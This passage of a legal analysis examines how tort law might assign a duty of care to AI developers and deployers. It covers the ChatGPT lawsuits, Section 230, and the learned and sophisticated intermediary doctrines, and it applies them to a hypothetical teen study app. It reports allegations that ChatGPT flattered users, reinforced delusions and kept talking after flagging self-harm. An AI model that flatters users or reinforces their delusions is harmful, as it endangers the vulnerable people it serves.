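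OpenAI asked the federal court to dismiss or pause the son's case because of the overlap, but Judge Richard Seeborg refused in April 2026. Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* quotes his reasoning that whether ChatGPT encouraged delusions in a way that caused Adams's death was "not necessarily coextensive" with whether it caused her son's suicide. A failure-to-warn claim also depends on what the company knew or should have known about a particular risk, and the risk of violence towards others may differ from the risk of self-harm. A developer might therefore have a duty to warn about one danger and not the other, even when both arise from the same conversations.

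These rulings are all procedural, and the order about the alleged stalker's account was temporary. None of them decides whether OpenAI owed anyone a duty of care.

### The attorneys general suits

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI, each in their own state's courts. Their main accusation, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), is that OpenAI made unfounded safety claims, particularly to parents. The complaints share long identical passages. In them, the attorneys general criticise the 12+ and 13+ age ratings that OpenAI claimed for its app, accuse it of collecting children's data without proper consent, and list harms including encouragement of suicide, reinforcement of delusions and dangerous medical advice. Iowa adds a claim about the testing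 of autonomous agents.

Florida had already sued OpenAI and Altman in June. A federal judge returned the case, which includes consumer protection claims, to state court in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*).

A state that accuses a company of deceiving the public does not have to show that the company owed a duty of care to a particular child. These suits may therefore end in large penalties without settling who owes that duty. They could still help an injured user, because documents a state obtains about what OpenAI knew may later become evidence in a private claim.

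### What carries over to another company's app

OpenAI runs every part of ChatGPT. When a deployer builds its own app on a hosted model, control of the features that the plaintiffs complain about is split:

| Allegation about ChatGPT | Who controls the feature in a deployer's app |
|---|---|
| Memory accumulates intimate details | The deployer |
| Model flatters and agrees with the user | The developer through training; the deployer can reduce or worsen it with the system prompt |
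| Chatbot has a humanlike manner | Both; the deployer chooses any name, voice or character |
| Conversations run on without limit | Mainly the deployer |
| Company ignored warning signs | Both may have flags, but the deployer is better able to identify the user |
| Company overstated the product's safety | Whichever company made the claim |

A finding that OpenAI trained a model to be dangerously agreeable would carry over well to cases about other companies' apps, since those apps may run on the same model. A finding about ChatGPT's memory would have little bearing on the developer's duty to a user of another company's app. A duty based on a special relationship with ChatGPT's account holders would be the hardest to extend to that user, because the user normally has no account with the developer.

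### Section 230 and free speech

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 is one of two federal defences that could defeat a claim even where state law recognises a duty. It protects an online service from being treated as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided, which is why an injured person usually cannot sue a social network over another user's post. The law firm Houston Harbaugh notes in discussing *Raine* that this defence is difficult for a developer to use because its own machine generated the words.

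A deployer may have a slightly better argument than a developer for protection under Section 230, the US law that shields online services from liability for content provided by others, because the reply came from another company's model. But the law does not protect a service that helped to create the content, and a deployer writes the system prompt and selects what the model receives. It also does not clearly cover careless design. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), a federal appeals court allowed parents to sue over a speed display in Snapchat that had allegedly encouraged their sons to drive too fast, because the claim did not depend on anything a user had posted. Code that fails to send the model a stored medical fact looks more like the speed display than like a post.

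One version of the free-speech defence, which relies on the First Amendment, is that a model's output reflects its developer's expressive choices in training and fine-tuning. FIRE, a free-speech group, made this argument in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) in the Florida chatbot case, *Garcia*, after the judge had declined to accept at an early stage that such output was speech. In the Florida State University case, the widow of one of the victims replied that free speech could not shield OpenAI's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

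These defences are hard for a developer to combine. The more it insists that a reply expresses its own choices, the harder it is to argue under Section 230 that somebody else provided the information.

Older law on books gives the free-speech defence some support. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became seriously ill after relying on an encyclopedia to identify wild mushrooms. A federal appeal court held that the publisher had no duty to check the book's accuracy, partly because it feared that such a duty would inhibit the spread of ideas. A developer could make the same argument about a chatbot's answer on sleep medicines. But unlike the encyclopedia, which gave every reader the same text, a chatbot answers one person's question about what to take, and its developer can test and correct it continually.

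Social media cases offer a recent comparison. In June 2026 a California judge upheld a jury's verdict against Meta and YouTube for harm to a minor, despite arguments based on Section 230 and the First Amendment, according to Boies Schiller Flexner's *What the Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow for AI Tort Litigation*. The firm expects the law to remain unsettled until appeals courts rule and cautions that judges may treat language models differently from social media.

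### The argument for relying on negligence

Plaintiffs in these cases usually plead products liability and negligence together. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence should be the main basis for liability because it is flexible enough for a technology with so many uses. It also lets a court consider the benefits that a model brings to people who never pay for it. Under a general rule of strict liability, a developer would pay for the harm but could not charge for those benefits, which might discourage it from releasing a useful model.

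One objection to products liability is that it covers too little. It fits the sale of a finished product to a consumer, but it is awkward for judging how a developer stores its weights, uses a model internally, releases it openly or gives selected customers private access. It also focuses on the product and the interests of its consumers, when the failure may lie in the developer's procedures or the victim may be a bystander such as Suzanne Adams.

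A court could also apply vicarious liability, the rule that makes employers pay for their employees' wrongs, by treating the model like an employee and its developer like the employer. But it would then need a standard for careless behaviour by a machine, and Ramakrishnan identifies choosing that standard as a problem. A model might be safer than most people at one task but make mistakes at another that no person would make.

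Ramakrishnan proposes two changes to negligence law. First, courts would recognise a duty to avoid purely economic or emotional injury when a model behaves much like a person committing a serious wrong. Second, they would adopt a "malfunction doctrine". If a model did something resembling a crime or an intentional wrong, or clearly fell short of the safety people could legitimately expect, the plaintiff could go to a jury without further proof of how the developer had been careless.

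The malfunction doctrine would help users who cannot show which training decision produced a reply. But the threat of liability would still discourage developers from investigating and disclosing risks, as Ramakrishnan acknowledges. Ramakrishnan therefore wants regulators or independent experts to check developers' work before anyone is hurt. This disincentive seems a sound reason not to expect too much from lawsuits, since a developer that doesn't test its model on questions about medicines has no bad results to hand over.

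### Duty in the study app case

The firm almost certainly owed the girl a duty of care. It invited teenagers to ask questions and wrote the code that determined which facts about them reached the model. A wrong answer about medicines was a foreseeable result of that conduct, so her lawyer would not need to prove a special relationship.

The developer's duty is more debatable but still likely. The developer supplied a model that answered questions about medicines, and its rule about minors shows that it expected some apps to serve them. It could also expect people to leave things out when they ask for advice. If her question used the word "add", that was a hint that she was already taking something. The developer would emphasise that the firm withheld the crucial fact and that a duty to every user of every app would be very wide. A judge could accept both points as relevant to breach and still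 find a duty, because the developer's model produced the advice.

Neither company could rely on the older rule about suicide, because the girl was not trying to harm herself and did what the app had told her she could do. Her age would raise the standard of care for the firm, which knew that its users were teenagers. It would also raise the standard for the developer if the court held it responsible for knowing what one question at sign-up would have revealed. Both companies, if careless, would be liable for the full injury even if she reacted unusually badly to the combination.

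Ramakrishnan's malfunction doctrine would be most useful against the developer. A jury might think that any system answering a question about medicines should first check what else the person takes. The case for a malfunction would be stronger if the model's input had included the girl's antidepressant and the model had still answered yes. The girl's lawyer would hardly need the doctrine against the firm, because the code and the database entry show what went wrong.

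Special relationships would have mattered much more if she had told the app that she planned to hurt herself and the model had replied sensibly with a helpline number. Neither company would have given her bad advice, so her lawyer would have to show that one of them had a duty to do more. The firm is the better candidate because it has her account and perhaps a parent's email address. The developer might have flagged the message without knowing who sent it, so a court probably couldn't reasonably expect it to do more than alert the firm.

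## Testing whether the app company counts as a learned intermediary

Under the learned intermediary doctrine, drug makers usually meet their duty to warn patients by warning the prescribing doctor, who then decides what to tell the patient. In the study app case, the developer would like a court to treat the app company like the doctor, so that an adequate warning to the company would satisfy the developer's duty to the girl.

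### From Sterling Drug to the Restatement

A company must ordinarily warn the people its product foreseeably endangers, whoever bought it. Prescription drugs became an exception with *Sterling Drug v. Cornish* (1966), in which an arthritis drug had damaged a patient's sight. The federal appeals court described the patient's doctor as a "learned intermediary" between purchaser and manufacturer, apparently coining the phrase, as Justice O'Hern noted in *Perez v. Wyeth Laboratories Inc.* (1999). Sterling Drug still lost because it had not properly warned the doctors. The doctrine changes who must receive the warning but doesn't excuse the manufacturer from giving one.

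Courts still quote Judge John Minor Wisdom's explanation in *Reyes v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1974). He wrote that prescription drugs are complicated and affect people differently, and that the doctor understands the drug, knows the patient, and can weigh the benefit against the danger for that person.

Under the rule in section 6(d) of the 1998 products liability Restatement, a drug is defective if its maker fails to give reasonable warnings to the health-care providers "who are in a position to reduce the risks of harm". The maker must warn the patient directly if it knows, or has reason to know, that those providers will not be in that position. According to a comment, a provider may sometimes have only a "much-diminished role as an evaluator or decisionmaker".

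By 2012, the highest courts of at least 35 states had adopted some form of the learned intermediary doctrine or cited it with approval, according to Justice Green's opinion for the Texas Supreme Court in *Centocor, Inc. v. Patricia Hamilton and Thomas Hamilton* (2012).

### Five questions to ask about an intermediary

Courts don't apply the doctrine as a formal checklist, but their opinions rely on five facts about doctors. A judge could ask about the same facts when the intermediary is a deployer:

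- Is it trained to understand the risk?
- Does it know the individual user?
- Does it make a judgement about that user before the product reaches them?
- Does it control access to the product?
- Does it owe the user a duty of its own to pass on the warning?

Whether the intermediary has its own duty matters because the doctrine takes a claim away from the patient. Justice Groban explained in the California Supreme Court case *Himes v. Somatics, LLC* (2024) that if the manufacturer has properly warned the doctor and the doctor says nothing, the patient can sue the doctor but not the manufacturer. Patients can accept losing that claim only because doctors have a legal duty to tell them about risks that would affect their decision.

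Some courts have also reasoned that drug manufacturers would have difficulty reaching patients, since pharmacists traditionally dispensed prescription drugs from bulk containers. A developer could hardly make this argument, because its model generates the text the user reads.

An earlier Texas case that Green quotes would help the developer more. The court accepted that a manufacturer might be able to warn patients directly, but thought it better for them to hear the warning from their own doctor. The developer would still have to show that the app company resembles a doctor.

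### Vaccination clinics without doctors

Glynn Davis was 39 and healthy when he took an oral polio vaccine at a mass clinic in West Yellowstone, Montana, in March 1963. Within 30 days he had symptoms of polio, and the illness left him paralysed from the waist down. The town had no doctor, so a pharmacist gave out the vaccine. Wyeth, the manufacturer, had supplied a printed warning with each 100-dose bottle, but the pharmacist did not read it and Davis never saw it.

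In *Davis v. Wyeth Laboratories, Inc.* (1968), Judge Merrill rejected Wyeth's argument that its salesman had done enough by telling the local medical society about a vaccine's risk. The vaccine was officially a prescription drug, but the clinic gave it to "all comers" without a doctor weighing the risk for each person. In those conditions, the manufacturer must either warn consumers itself or oblige its customer to warn them. Wyeth knew that neither was happening, because its salesman had helped to set up the clinics. Judge Hamlin dissented, noting that the medical society had learned of the risk and decided to proceed.

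Wyeth also argued that the risk, less than one case per million doses, was too small to matter. Merrill compared it with the risk of going without the vaccine. The Surgeon General had put the natural rate of paralytic polio among people over 20 at about 0.9 per million for 1962, so Davis ran roughly the same risk either way. Merrill concluded that a person facing that choice, with paralysis as the possible result, was entitled to a warning. The decision would help plaintiffs respond to an AI developer that argues that only a tiny proportion of users are harmed.

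*Reyes* involved an infant who developed polio after a nurse gave her the vaccine at a county clinic in Texas. The court again required a direct warning, because no doctor had decided that she should have the vaccine. The same court later refused to extend this exception to a child who received the vaccine from a nurse in a doctor's office, because the child's own doctor had prescribed it.

### Contraceptives and advertising

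Courts have sometimes required a direct warning even when a doctor wrote the prescription. Carole MacDonald's gynaecologist prescribed her the contraceptive pill and renewed the prescription once a year. After about three years she had a stroke that destroyed roughly a fifth of her brain tissue. The printed warnings she received mentioned abnormal blood clotting and the risk to organs such as the brain, but did not include the word "stroke". A jury found that Ortho, the manufacturer, had adequately warned the gynaecologist but not MacDonald.

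The trial judge overturned the verdict, and Justice Abrams restored it in *MacDonald v. Ortho Pharmaceutical Corp.* (1985). She reasoned that a healthy woman who chooses the pill usually makes the decision herself, with the doctor in a relatively passive role. She may then see the doctor only once a year, which leaves little chance to ask questions. Ortho could easily give her written warnings, and federal rules already required some. In dissent, Justice O'Connor replied that a doctor still had to judge whether the pill suited the patient, and that almost every other court had applied the ordinary rule to contraceptives.

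A manufacturer can satisfy a duty to warn patients directly. Hoffman (2016) describes *Niedner*, a later Massachusetts case in which the court found a contraceptive's warnings about blood clots "plain, numerous and comprehensive".

New Jersey's highest court created a broader exception in *Perez*. According to the plaintiffs, Wyeth had advertised Norplant, a contraceptive that doctors implant in the arm, on television and in women's magazines without mentioning that removal could cause pain and permanent scars. O'Hern found most of the traditional reasons for the doctrine out of date. The old assumption that the doctor knew best had given way in law to informed choice by patients. Doctors had little time to explain drugs, and only a third of patients in a 1997 survey said their doctors had told them about dangerous side effects. Drug companies had spent $1.3 billion on consumer advertising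 in 1998, so they could evidently reach patients. The only traditional reason that might still hold was the complexity of the subject.

The court decided that a manufacturer that advertises to patients may have to warn them too, but following federal advertising rules will normally meet this duty. The doctor's duty continues. O'Hern gave the example of a diabetic patient who asks for an advertised drug that is dangerous for diabetics, and whose overworked doctor never asks about diabetes. He thought neither the doctor nor the manufacturer should escape responsibility entirely in that case. Justice Pollock dissented because he thought New Jersey's legislature had already adopted the doctrine by statute.

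The advertising exception would apply to the study app's developer only if the developer had promoted its model to teenagers or their parents. The diabetic example is more useful to the girl because she too asked about a medicine without mentioning the fact that made it dangerous, and nobody checked.

### Courts that refused the advertising exception

Patricia Hamilton took Remicade, an infusion treatment, for Crohn's disease. After her first infusion started, a nurse showed her a video from the manufacturer, Centocor. The leaflet for her doctors mentioned lupus-like syndrome, the side effect Hamilton said she developed, but the video did not. A trial court awarded about $4.6 million. An appeals court upheld most of the award and created an exception to the learned intermediary rule for advertising aimed at patients.

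The Texas Supreme Court reversed the decision in *Centocor*. Hamilton and her doctor had chosen the drug before she saw the video, so the video could not have prompted her to ask for it. Green also stressed that patients can obtain prescription drugs only through a doctor or other authorised professional, no matter how much advertising they see. He left open whether Texas should make an exception for a manufacturer that intentionally misleads patients.

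His opinion also explains why a developer would prefer the drug rule to its equivalent for other products. A supplier in another industry has to show that it was reasonable to rely on an intermediary to pass on the warning, but a drug maker in Texas does not if the patient received the drug through a doctor.

At least five other jurisdictions had by then declined to follow New Jersey. West Virginia's highest court agreed with New Jersey's reasoning but went further in *State ex rel. Johnson & Johnson v. Karl* (2007), rejecting the whole doctrine because it saw no benefit in a rule that needed so many exceptions. The state legislature restored the doctrine by statute in 2016.

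Lawyers therefore need to check the relevant state's law. The law firm Reed Smith publishes a 50-state survey for defence lawyers and encourages them to argue for the doctrine even where a state has no directly applicable precedent.

### What a better warning would have changed

Under this doctrine, an injured patient must prove that the manufacturer's warning to the doctor was inadequate and that a better warning would have prevented the injury. *Himes* concerned the second requirement.

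Michelle Himes had severe depression, which worsened even though she tried at least nine drugs. Her doctor gave her electroconvulsive therapy 26 times using a device made by Somatics. She alleged that the treatment caused permanent brain damage and memory loss, and that she had been warned only about short-term memory loss. The doctor testified that he would still have recommended it even if he had known of the more serious risks, and a federal trial judge ruled for Somatics on that basis.

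The California Supreme Court held that a patient can succeed even if the doctor's recommendation would have stayed the same. She must show that the doctor would have passed on the stronger warning and that a prudent person in her position would then have refused the treatment despite the doctor's advice. It is not enough for her to say in hindsight that she would have refused. In *Centocor*, by contrast, the Texas court looked for evidence that a better warning would have changed the doctors' decisions to prescribe, and Hamilton had none.

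Groban also rejected Himes's argument that a manufacturer that fails to warn the doctor must warn the patient directly. The patient can still sue over the failure to warn the doctor. If a court treated the study app's firm as a doctor, the girl would have to base her claim on what the developer told the firm, not on its failure to warn her.

Suppose the developer knew that its model often answered questions about combining medicines without asking what else the user took, but never told its customers. The girl could try to prove that the app company would have changed its code, if it had known, to send the model its record of her antidepressant with every health question. In California she could instead try to prove that the company would have shown her a warning and that a careful 15-year-old would then have asked a pharmacist.

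The developer would look for evidence that the firm ignored safety notices. If nobody there ever opened them, another notice would probably have made no difference. Somatics made a similar argument about Himes's doctor, but the California court did not decide whether that argument would defeat the claim.

### Applying the questions to three deployers

In *Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice*, Etkin and Joralemon (2026) distinguish AI that assists a clinician from AI that advises patients directly. When software flags a drug interaction in a hospital record and a doctor decides what to do about it, the learned intermediary doctrine may still protect the AI's developer. They argue that the basis for the doctrine disappears when a chatbot advises the patient and no clinician is involved. It remains unsettled which kind of claim the patient would then have against the developer.

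The table includes one deployer of each kind and one that falls between them. The therapy service is hypothetical. Its licensed therapists see clients regularly, and its chatbot talks to those clients between sessions.

| | Hospital whose clinicians review outputs | Licensed therapy service | Study app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to understand the risk | Yes | Yes for mental health, but usually not for medicines | Nothing suggests so |
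| Knows the user | Yes, from records and examination | Yes, from sessions | Stored the key fact, but its code left that fact out |
| Makes an individual judgement | Yes, if clinicians have time to review properly | Perhaps about who should use the chatbot, but not about each reply | No |
| Controls access | Yes | Yes for its own chatbot | Controls the app, but not the sleep medicine |
| Owes its own duty to inform | Yes, a professional duty | Yes, a professional duty | Only an ordinary duty of care |

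Among companies and institutions that deploy AI, a hospital most closely matches a learned intermediary. Most legal experts hold a radiologist who confirms or rejects an AI's suggestion responsible for the final decision, according to *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* (2026).

A clinician may not be able to tell when the AI is wrong. *From “assistant” to “autonomous”* (2026) points out that a language model can invent a fluent chain of evidence, and that a clinician in a busy workplace is less able to detect this than the developer. *Beyond Automation* (2026) says the comparison between AI and drugs is strained when an individual clinician cannot verify how a system behaves.

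These are good reasons for caution, but doctors can't check a drug's chemistry either, so they rely on information about its side effects. The Remicade leaflet reported that three trial patients had developed lupus-like symptoms and instructed doctors to stop treatment if such symptoms appeared. A developer could give hospitals similarly specific information, such as how often its model misses drug interactions and which ones it tends to miss. A notice that "AI can make mistakes" would give a doctor very little to act on.

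Doctors also need enough time and independence to disagree with the model. If a hospital expects one doctor to approve hundreds of outputs in a shift, the review may become a formality, and a developer that knows this would have trouble relying on the doctrine. *Ethical and Legal Challenges* reports that doctors might one day be liable for ignoring an accurate tool, which may also pressure them to defer to it.

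The therapy service employs the right kind of professional, but *Davis* suggests that a court would also look at what those professionals do. If therapists decide which clients should use the chatbot and read the conversations regularly, they resemble prescribing doctors. *MacDonald* is a better guide if a client talks to the chatbot alone every night and sees her therapist once a month, since she could easily be warned on the screen. The therapists' training also has to match the danger. Most therapists cannot prescribe drugs, so a developer could not sensibly rely on them to catch a mistake about a sleep medicine.

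The study app is the weakest candidate. A doctor's knowledge of a patient matters because the doctor uses it to make a decision. The developer would emphasise that the firm knew about the antidepressant, but nobody considered whether the medicine was safe for this girl, and she did not need anyone's permission to buy it. In *Davis*, Merrill grouped over-the-counter drugs with the mass clinic, where a warning to the immediate buyer is not enough.

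A court would probably refuse to treat the firm as a learned intermediary. The developer could point out that *Davis* allows a manufacturer to require its customer to give the warning, and that its own terms required safeguards for minors. But those terms contained nothing specific about medicines, and the developer never asked whether the firm served minors. The developer could still argue that it reasonably relied on a business customer, but that is a separate rule, under which it would have more to prove.

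### Whether the AI itself could be the intermediary

Some defence lawyers think AI could strengthen the doctrine. Winston & Strawn's *A New Intermediary* (2025) argues that the doctrine assumes doctors know more about drugs than patients do, and that AI could add to their knowledge. If a doctor and an AI system recommend the same drug, the case for relying on the doctor is stronger. The law firm also suggests that an AI system advising patients on its own might count as a learned intermediary.

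Agreement between a doctor and a model is reassuring if they reached their conclusions separately, but much less so if the doctor read the model's answer first, especially if that answer came with convincing but invented evidence.

Treating a model as an intermediary in its own right raises more serious problems. Etkin and Joralemon cite a 2024 study in which ChatGPT reported no interaction between verapamil and the Covid treatment Paxlovid, although together they can cause dangerously low blood pressure. Nearly three-quarters of ChatGPT's answers to drug questions in the study were incomplete or wrong. Newer models may do much better, but even a well-informed model has only the patient information the app sends it, and it usually has no control over access to a drug. One exception is a pilot scheme in Utah that lets an AI platform called Doctronic renew certain prescriptions.

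A model also cannot owe a legal duty or pay compensation. If a drug maker could satisfy its duty by warning a model, patients would need some company, most obviously the developer or the deployer, to take over the doctor's responsibilities. Winston & Strawn's argument could therefore help drug makers while leaving AI companies with more legal responsibility.

### The girl's own doctor

The study app case involves one conventional learned intermediary, the doctor who prescribed the antidepressant. The drug's manufacturer could rely on having warned that doctor, but the AI developer could not rely on the doctor, because it gave the doctor no warning and the doctor had no part in the app's answer.

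Etkin and Joralemon think doctors may nevertheless acquire a duty to ask patients about AI advice under ordinary malpractice law, which compares a doctor's conduct with what a reasonably careful doctor would have done. In a 2024 survey they cite, 21.5% of 2,406 American adults had used ChatGPT for health information, and nearly a third of those users had changed their medications because of its advice. Yet in a survey of almost 1,700 doctors, 29% said no patient had ever told them about using AI.

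They propose that clinicians ask a short question at the start of an appointment. Clinicians already have to ask what patients are taking, including over-the-counter products, but the answers may not include a medicine a patient is only considering. The question might not have helped the girl, because she may not have seen her doctor between telling the app about the antidepressant and asking about the sleep medicine. If she had seen the doctor and mentioned the app, the doctor could have told her not to use it for questions about medicines. A doctor who carelessly failed to ask might share the blame for her injury, but that would not make the firm a learned intermediary.

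## Testing whether the developer could rely on a business customer to pass on warnings

A developer whose customer does not resemble a doctor can still try a more general defence. Suppliers of chemicals, raw materials and parts often warn only the business that buys from them and leave it to warn everyone else. They may do this if the buyer is a sophisticated intermediary, a knowledgeable business that the supplier can reasonably rely on to pass warnings along. The supplier must prove that its reliance was reasonable.

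### The rule in the Restatements

Under section 388 of the 1965 Restatement, a supplier is liable for physical harm if it had reason to know that its product was likely to be dangerous, had no reason to think users would realise this, and did not take reasonable care to inform them. For a supplier that informs only an intermediary, the test in comment n is whether doing so gives "reasonable assurance" that the people in danger will get the information.

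Comment i to section 2 of the 1998 products liability Restatement carries the same rule forward. There is no fixed answer, and a court considers three main factors:

- how grave the danger is, which includes both the seriousness of the injury and the chance of it
- how likely the intermediary is to pass the information on
- how feasible and effective it would be to warn users directly

Courts use several names for this rule, including "sophisticated purchaser", "bulk supplier" and even "learned intermediary", so a lawyer looking for precedents has to check what each court decided. The similarly named sophisticated user defence applies when the injured person is the expert. A certified air-conditioning technician lost a claim over a well-known refrigerant risk because of this defence, but it would not help a developer sued by a 15-year-old.

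### The asbestos broker that lost

William Webb, a warehouseman and truck driver, handled Transite between 1969 and 1979. Transite was an asbestos cement pipe that left a dusty residue and carried no warning. In January 2011 he learned he had mesothelioma, a fatal cancer.

Johns-Manville, the pipe's manufacturer, bought some of its asbestos through Special Electric, a broker that dealt in crocidolite, the most toxic form. The recipe for Transite pipe did not include crocidolite, but traces got in because Johns-Manville recycled scraps of other products.

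Johns-Manville was a highly sophisticated buyer. It was the country's largest maker of asbestos products, had its own mine and research department, and had known of health hazards since the 1930s. The jury still found the broker, Special Electric, liable for failing to warn. It assigned 18% of the fault to Special Electric, 49% to Johns-Manville and 33% to others. The trial judge overturned the verdict, but the Supreme Court of California held in *Webb v. Special Electric Co., Inc.* (2016) that the evidence supported it.

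The court formally adopted the sophisticated intermediary rule for California and divided it into two parts. A supplier must prove both:

1. It adequately warned its buyer, or it knew that the buyer was aware, or should have been aware, of the specific danger.
2. It actually and reasonably relied on the buyer to warn the people who would later encounter the product.

Special Electric had trouble meeting the first part because the evidence conflicted on whether it had consistently warned Johns-Manville. A plant supervisor recalled that bags of crocidolite had no warning labels until the early 1980s. Johns-Manville plainly knew that asbestos was dangerous, but nothing showed that it knew how much more dangerous crocidolite was than other types. At least one person selling for Special Electric had told customers that crocidolite was safer.

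On the second part, the broker, Special Electric, had no evidence that it ever relied on Johns-Manville to warn anyone. Because the sales were decades old, the court would have accepted indirect evidence from the companies' dealings, but it found none. A former employee also testified that Johns-Manville had failed to warn its own workers before the mid-1970s, so a jury could have found any reliance unjustified. Special Electric also never asked for a jury instruction on the defence, a mistake that a developer's lawyers should avoid.

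Chief Justice Cantil-Sakauye agreed with the result but thought the first part too generous to suppliers. In her view, a supplier should have to warn its buyer or know that the buyer is actually aware of the danger, because warning a direct customer is such a small burden. She also doubted that suppliers still have no way to reach end users, given advances in information technology.

### The solvent suppliers that won

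On 6 March 1989 an explosion at Gotham Ink, a Massachusetts manufacturer, killed two workers. One worker had been pumping toluene, a flammable solvent, into a rusty drum that still held residue from an earlier batch. The drum was probably on an ungrounded trolley, and a static spark ignited the vapour.

The jury found for the solvent suppliers, and Chief Justice Marshall upheld the verdict in *Hoffman v. Houghton Chemical Corp.* (2001). In safety data sheets, the suppliers had told Gotham to keep toluene away from sparks and static electricity and had explained the dangers of reusing empty drums. Gotham could understand these warnings. It bought thousands of gallons of flammable chemicals a year, owned grounding equipment, and had written a data sheet for a cleaning fluid it made from the same solvents. Federal rules also required it to train its workers.

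Gotham was lax about safety, but there was no evidence that the suppliers knew this. Marshall thought it would be "crushingly" burdensome to make them warn every end user. Toluene arrives by tanker and goes into products as different as petrol and printing ink, and the supplier cannot control how each buyer trains its staff.

The suppliers in *Hoffman v. Houghton* had described to their buyer the danger that caused the accident, and the buyer understood it. Special Electric could not show that it had done the same.

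### Whether an API contract contains a warning

These cases concern physical materials, but the law firm Morrison Foerster, in *California Adopts the Sophisticated Intermediary Doctrine* (2016), thought *Webb* could apply to many kinds of component supplier, though it called the ruling "hardly a free pass". If a court applies the ruling to a hosted model, it should first examine what the developer told the deployer.

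A clause can require customers to protect minors without explaining what the danger is. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026) bans apps for minors without naming a hazard. Anthropic suggests safeguards that are more practical but still general. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* makes customers responsible for their users' compliance with the law and urges customers to think early about misuse. A deployer could follow all of this advice and still not know that a model answers questions about medicines without asking what else the person takes.

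A more relevant clause in OpenAI's current usage policies bars customers from offering tools that give tailored advice requiring a licence unless a suitable licensed professional is involved. A developer with such a clause could argue that a homework app should not have been advising on sleep medicines. The deployer would answer that it never set out to give medical advice, and that a general model will attempt almost any question unless someone stops it. The clause includes no information on how often that happens or how to prevent it. By contrast, Gotham's suppliers told it to avoid explosions by keeping toluene away from sparks.

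An adequate notice might read like this invented one, which a deployer could act on the same afternoon: "In our tests, the model answered 40 of 100 questions about combining medicines without asking what else the person was taking. Include the user's known medicines with every health question, or block such questions."

In the California case *Persons v. Salomon North America* (1990), a manufacturer of ski bindings had told a rental shop that the bindings were incompatible with certain untreated plastic boots, and explained how to recognise and treat the boots. A binding later failed to release during a skier's fall, and the court held that the manufacturer had met its duty by warning the shop.

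OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) offers customers something similar, a set of ready-made rules for a model that classifies harmful text. The rules cover six subjects, including dangerous challenges, harmful body ideals and age-restricted goods, but there is no separate set on medicines. OpenAI says the rules do not reflect the full extent of its internal safeguards. It also says that even experienced teams often struggle to turn safety goals into precise rules. A claimant could use that statement against any developer that merely told a small firm to add "appropriate" protections.

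Developers can inform deployers of a specific failure by reporting it in technical documentation, such as the test results they often publish with a new model. A general statement that AI can be wrong adds little, because most deployers already know that, just as Johns-Manville knew that asbestos was dangerous.

The litigation over Adam Raine's death suggests that a deployer might also need to know whether flagging a message stops the conversation. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI open-sources teen safety policies for developers amid mounting lawsuits*, court filings show that ChatGPT flagged hundreds of his messages for self-harm but never ended a session or alerted anyone. If a developer's hosted filters work the same way, the developer should tell customers that a flag will not stop the conversation, because they may otherwise assume that it does.

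Documentation must also reach the customer and stay current. The solvent suppliers sent their data sheets to Gotham periodically. A developer that publishes a long report on its website and then updates the model has done less than those suppliers, especially if the new version fails in different ways. Specific documentation is evidence of what the developer knew, which gives its lawyers a reason to keep the wording vague, but vague wording makes this defence harder to prove.

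### Whether the deployer already knew

A developer that gave no adequate warning can try to show that its customer was so knowledgeable that it should have known of the specific danger anyway. This is easier to show for chemicals than for models. Toluene behaves the same way whoever sells it, and Gotham had a small library on handling such solvents. Norhashim distinguishes between models as raw materials, which differ little from one another, and models as components, which reflect significant design choices by the developer. In the second case, the developer is probably the only party that knows the model's flaws in detail.

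A large deployer with its own testing team might discover those flaws, or might have found them in an earlier product. It would then struggle to complain that nobody had told it. A small firm that has tested the model with only a few dozen questions is less likely to know about them, even if its staff are good programmers.

### Whether the developer reasonably relied on the deployer

The second part of the *Webb* test first requires the developer to show that it actually relied on the deployer to pass on warnings. A developer that never asked about a product, like four of the five in PIRG's sign-up study, would have difficulty claiming that it relied on the deployer to warn teenagers, because it did not know whether any used the product. It could argue that it relied on every customer to follow the contract, whatever the product, and a jury might accept that. The developer would then have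 to show that this reliance was reasonable.

Many uses of a model, such as summarising invoices, carry little danger, so a developer can reasonably leave those customers unsupervised. Giving health advice to children is riskier. The Supreme Court of California explained that the supplier of an extremely dangerous product may need to take extra steps, such as asking how the intermediary handles warnings. A chatbot for teenagers is less dangerous than crocidolite, the type of asbestos in that case, but asking a customer what its app is for also takes much less effort than those steps.

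The court also considers what a reasonable supplier would have known about the deployer's reliability. The deployer's own duty to its users helps the developer, because businesses may generally assume that others will obey the law. That was one reason the ski-binding manufacturer won. But a supplier cannot ignore known facts that suggest a substantial risk that the warning won't reach users.

An intermediary may have a financial reason to withhold a warning that would make its product less attractive. For example, Common Sense Media found that some AI toys tie a child's attachment to subscription payments, and a seller with that business model may be reluctant to warn parents about dependence. A developer that knows how such a product makes money should be slower to assume that the seller will pass on a warning.

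The last factor is whether the developer could warn users directly, and this is where a model offered through an API differs most from bulk toluene. The solvent's suppliers could not attach a warning label that would stay with it once a customer had made it into ink. A hosted model writes the text that users see, so its developer could warn them through the model, for example by training it to add "check with a pharmacist" to an answer about medicines. The deployer might remove or override that advice, and some users would ignore it.

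The same difference weakens an argument based on California's separate bulk supplier rule. In *Artiglio v. General Electric* (1998), a silicone supplier owed no duty to warn people with breast implants because its material was not inherently dangerous, it sold in bulk to a sophisticated buyer, the buyer substantially changed the material, and the supplier had a limited role in the finished product. A hosted model's reply may reach the user word for word, and the developer's machines generate each reply. A developer whose customer had downloaded the weights and extensively retrained the model would be more like the silicone supplier.

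Like Anthropic, OpenAI emphasises that customers know their own products, and it calls those customers "best positioned" to understand the risks. That is mostly true, but it doesn't show that a developer could reasonably rely on them to pass on warnings. In *Hoffman v. Houghton*, Marshall held that the trial judge should not have asked jurors whether Gotham was in the "best position" to warn its workers. The jurors only had to decide whether the suppliers' reliance on Gotham was reasonable.

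### The case for relying on customers

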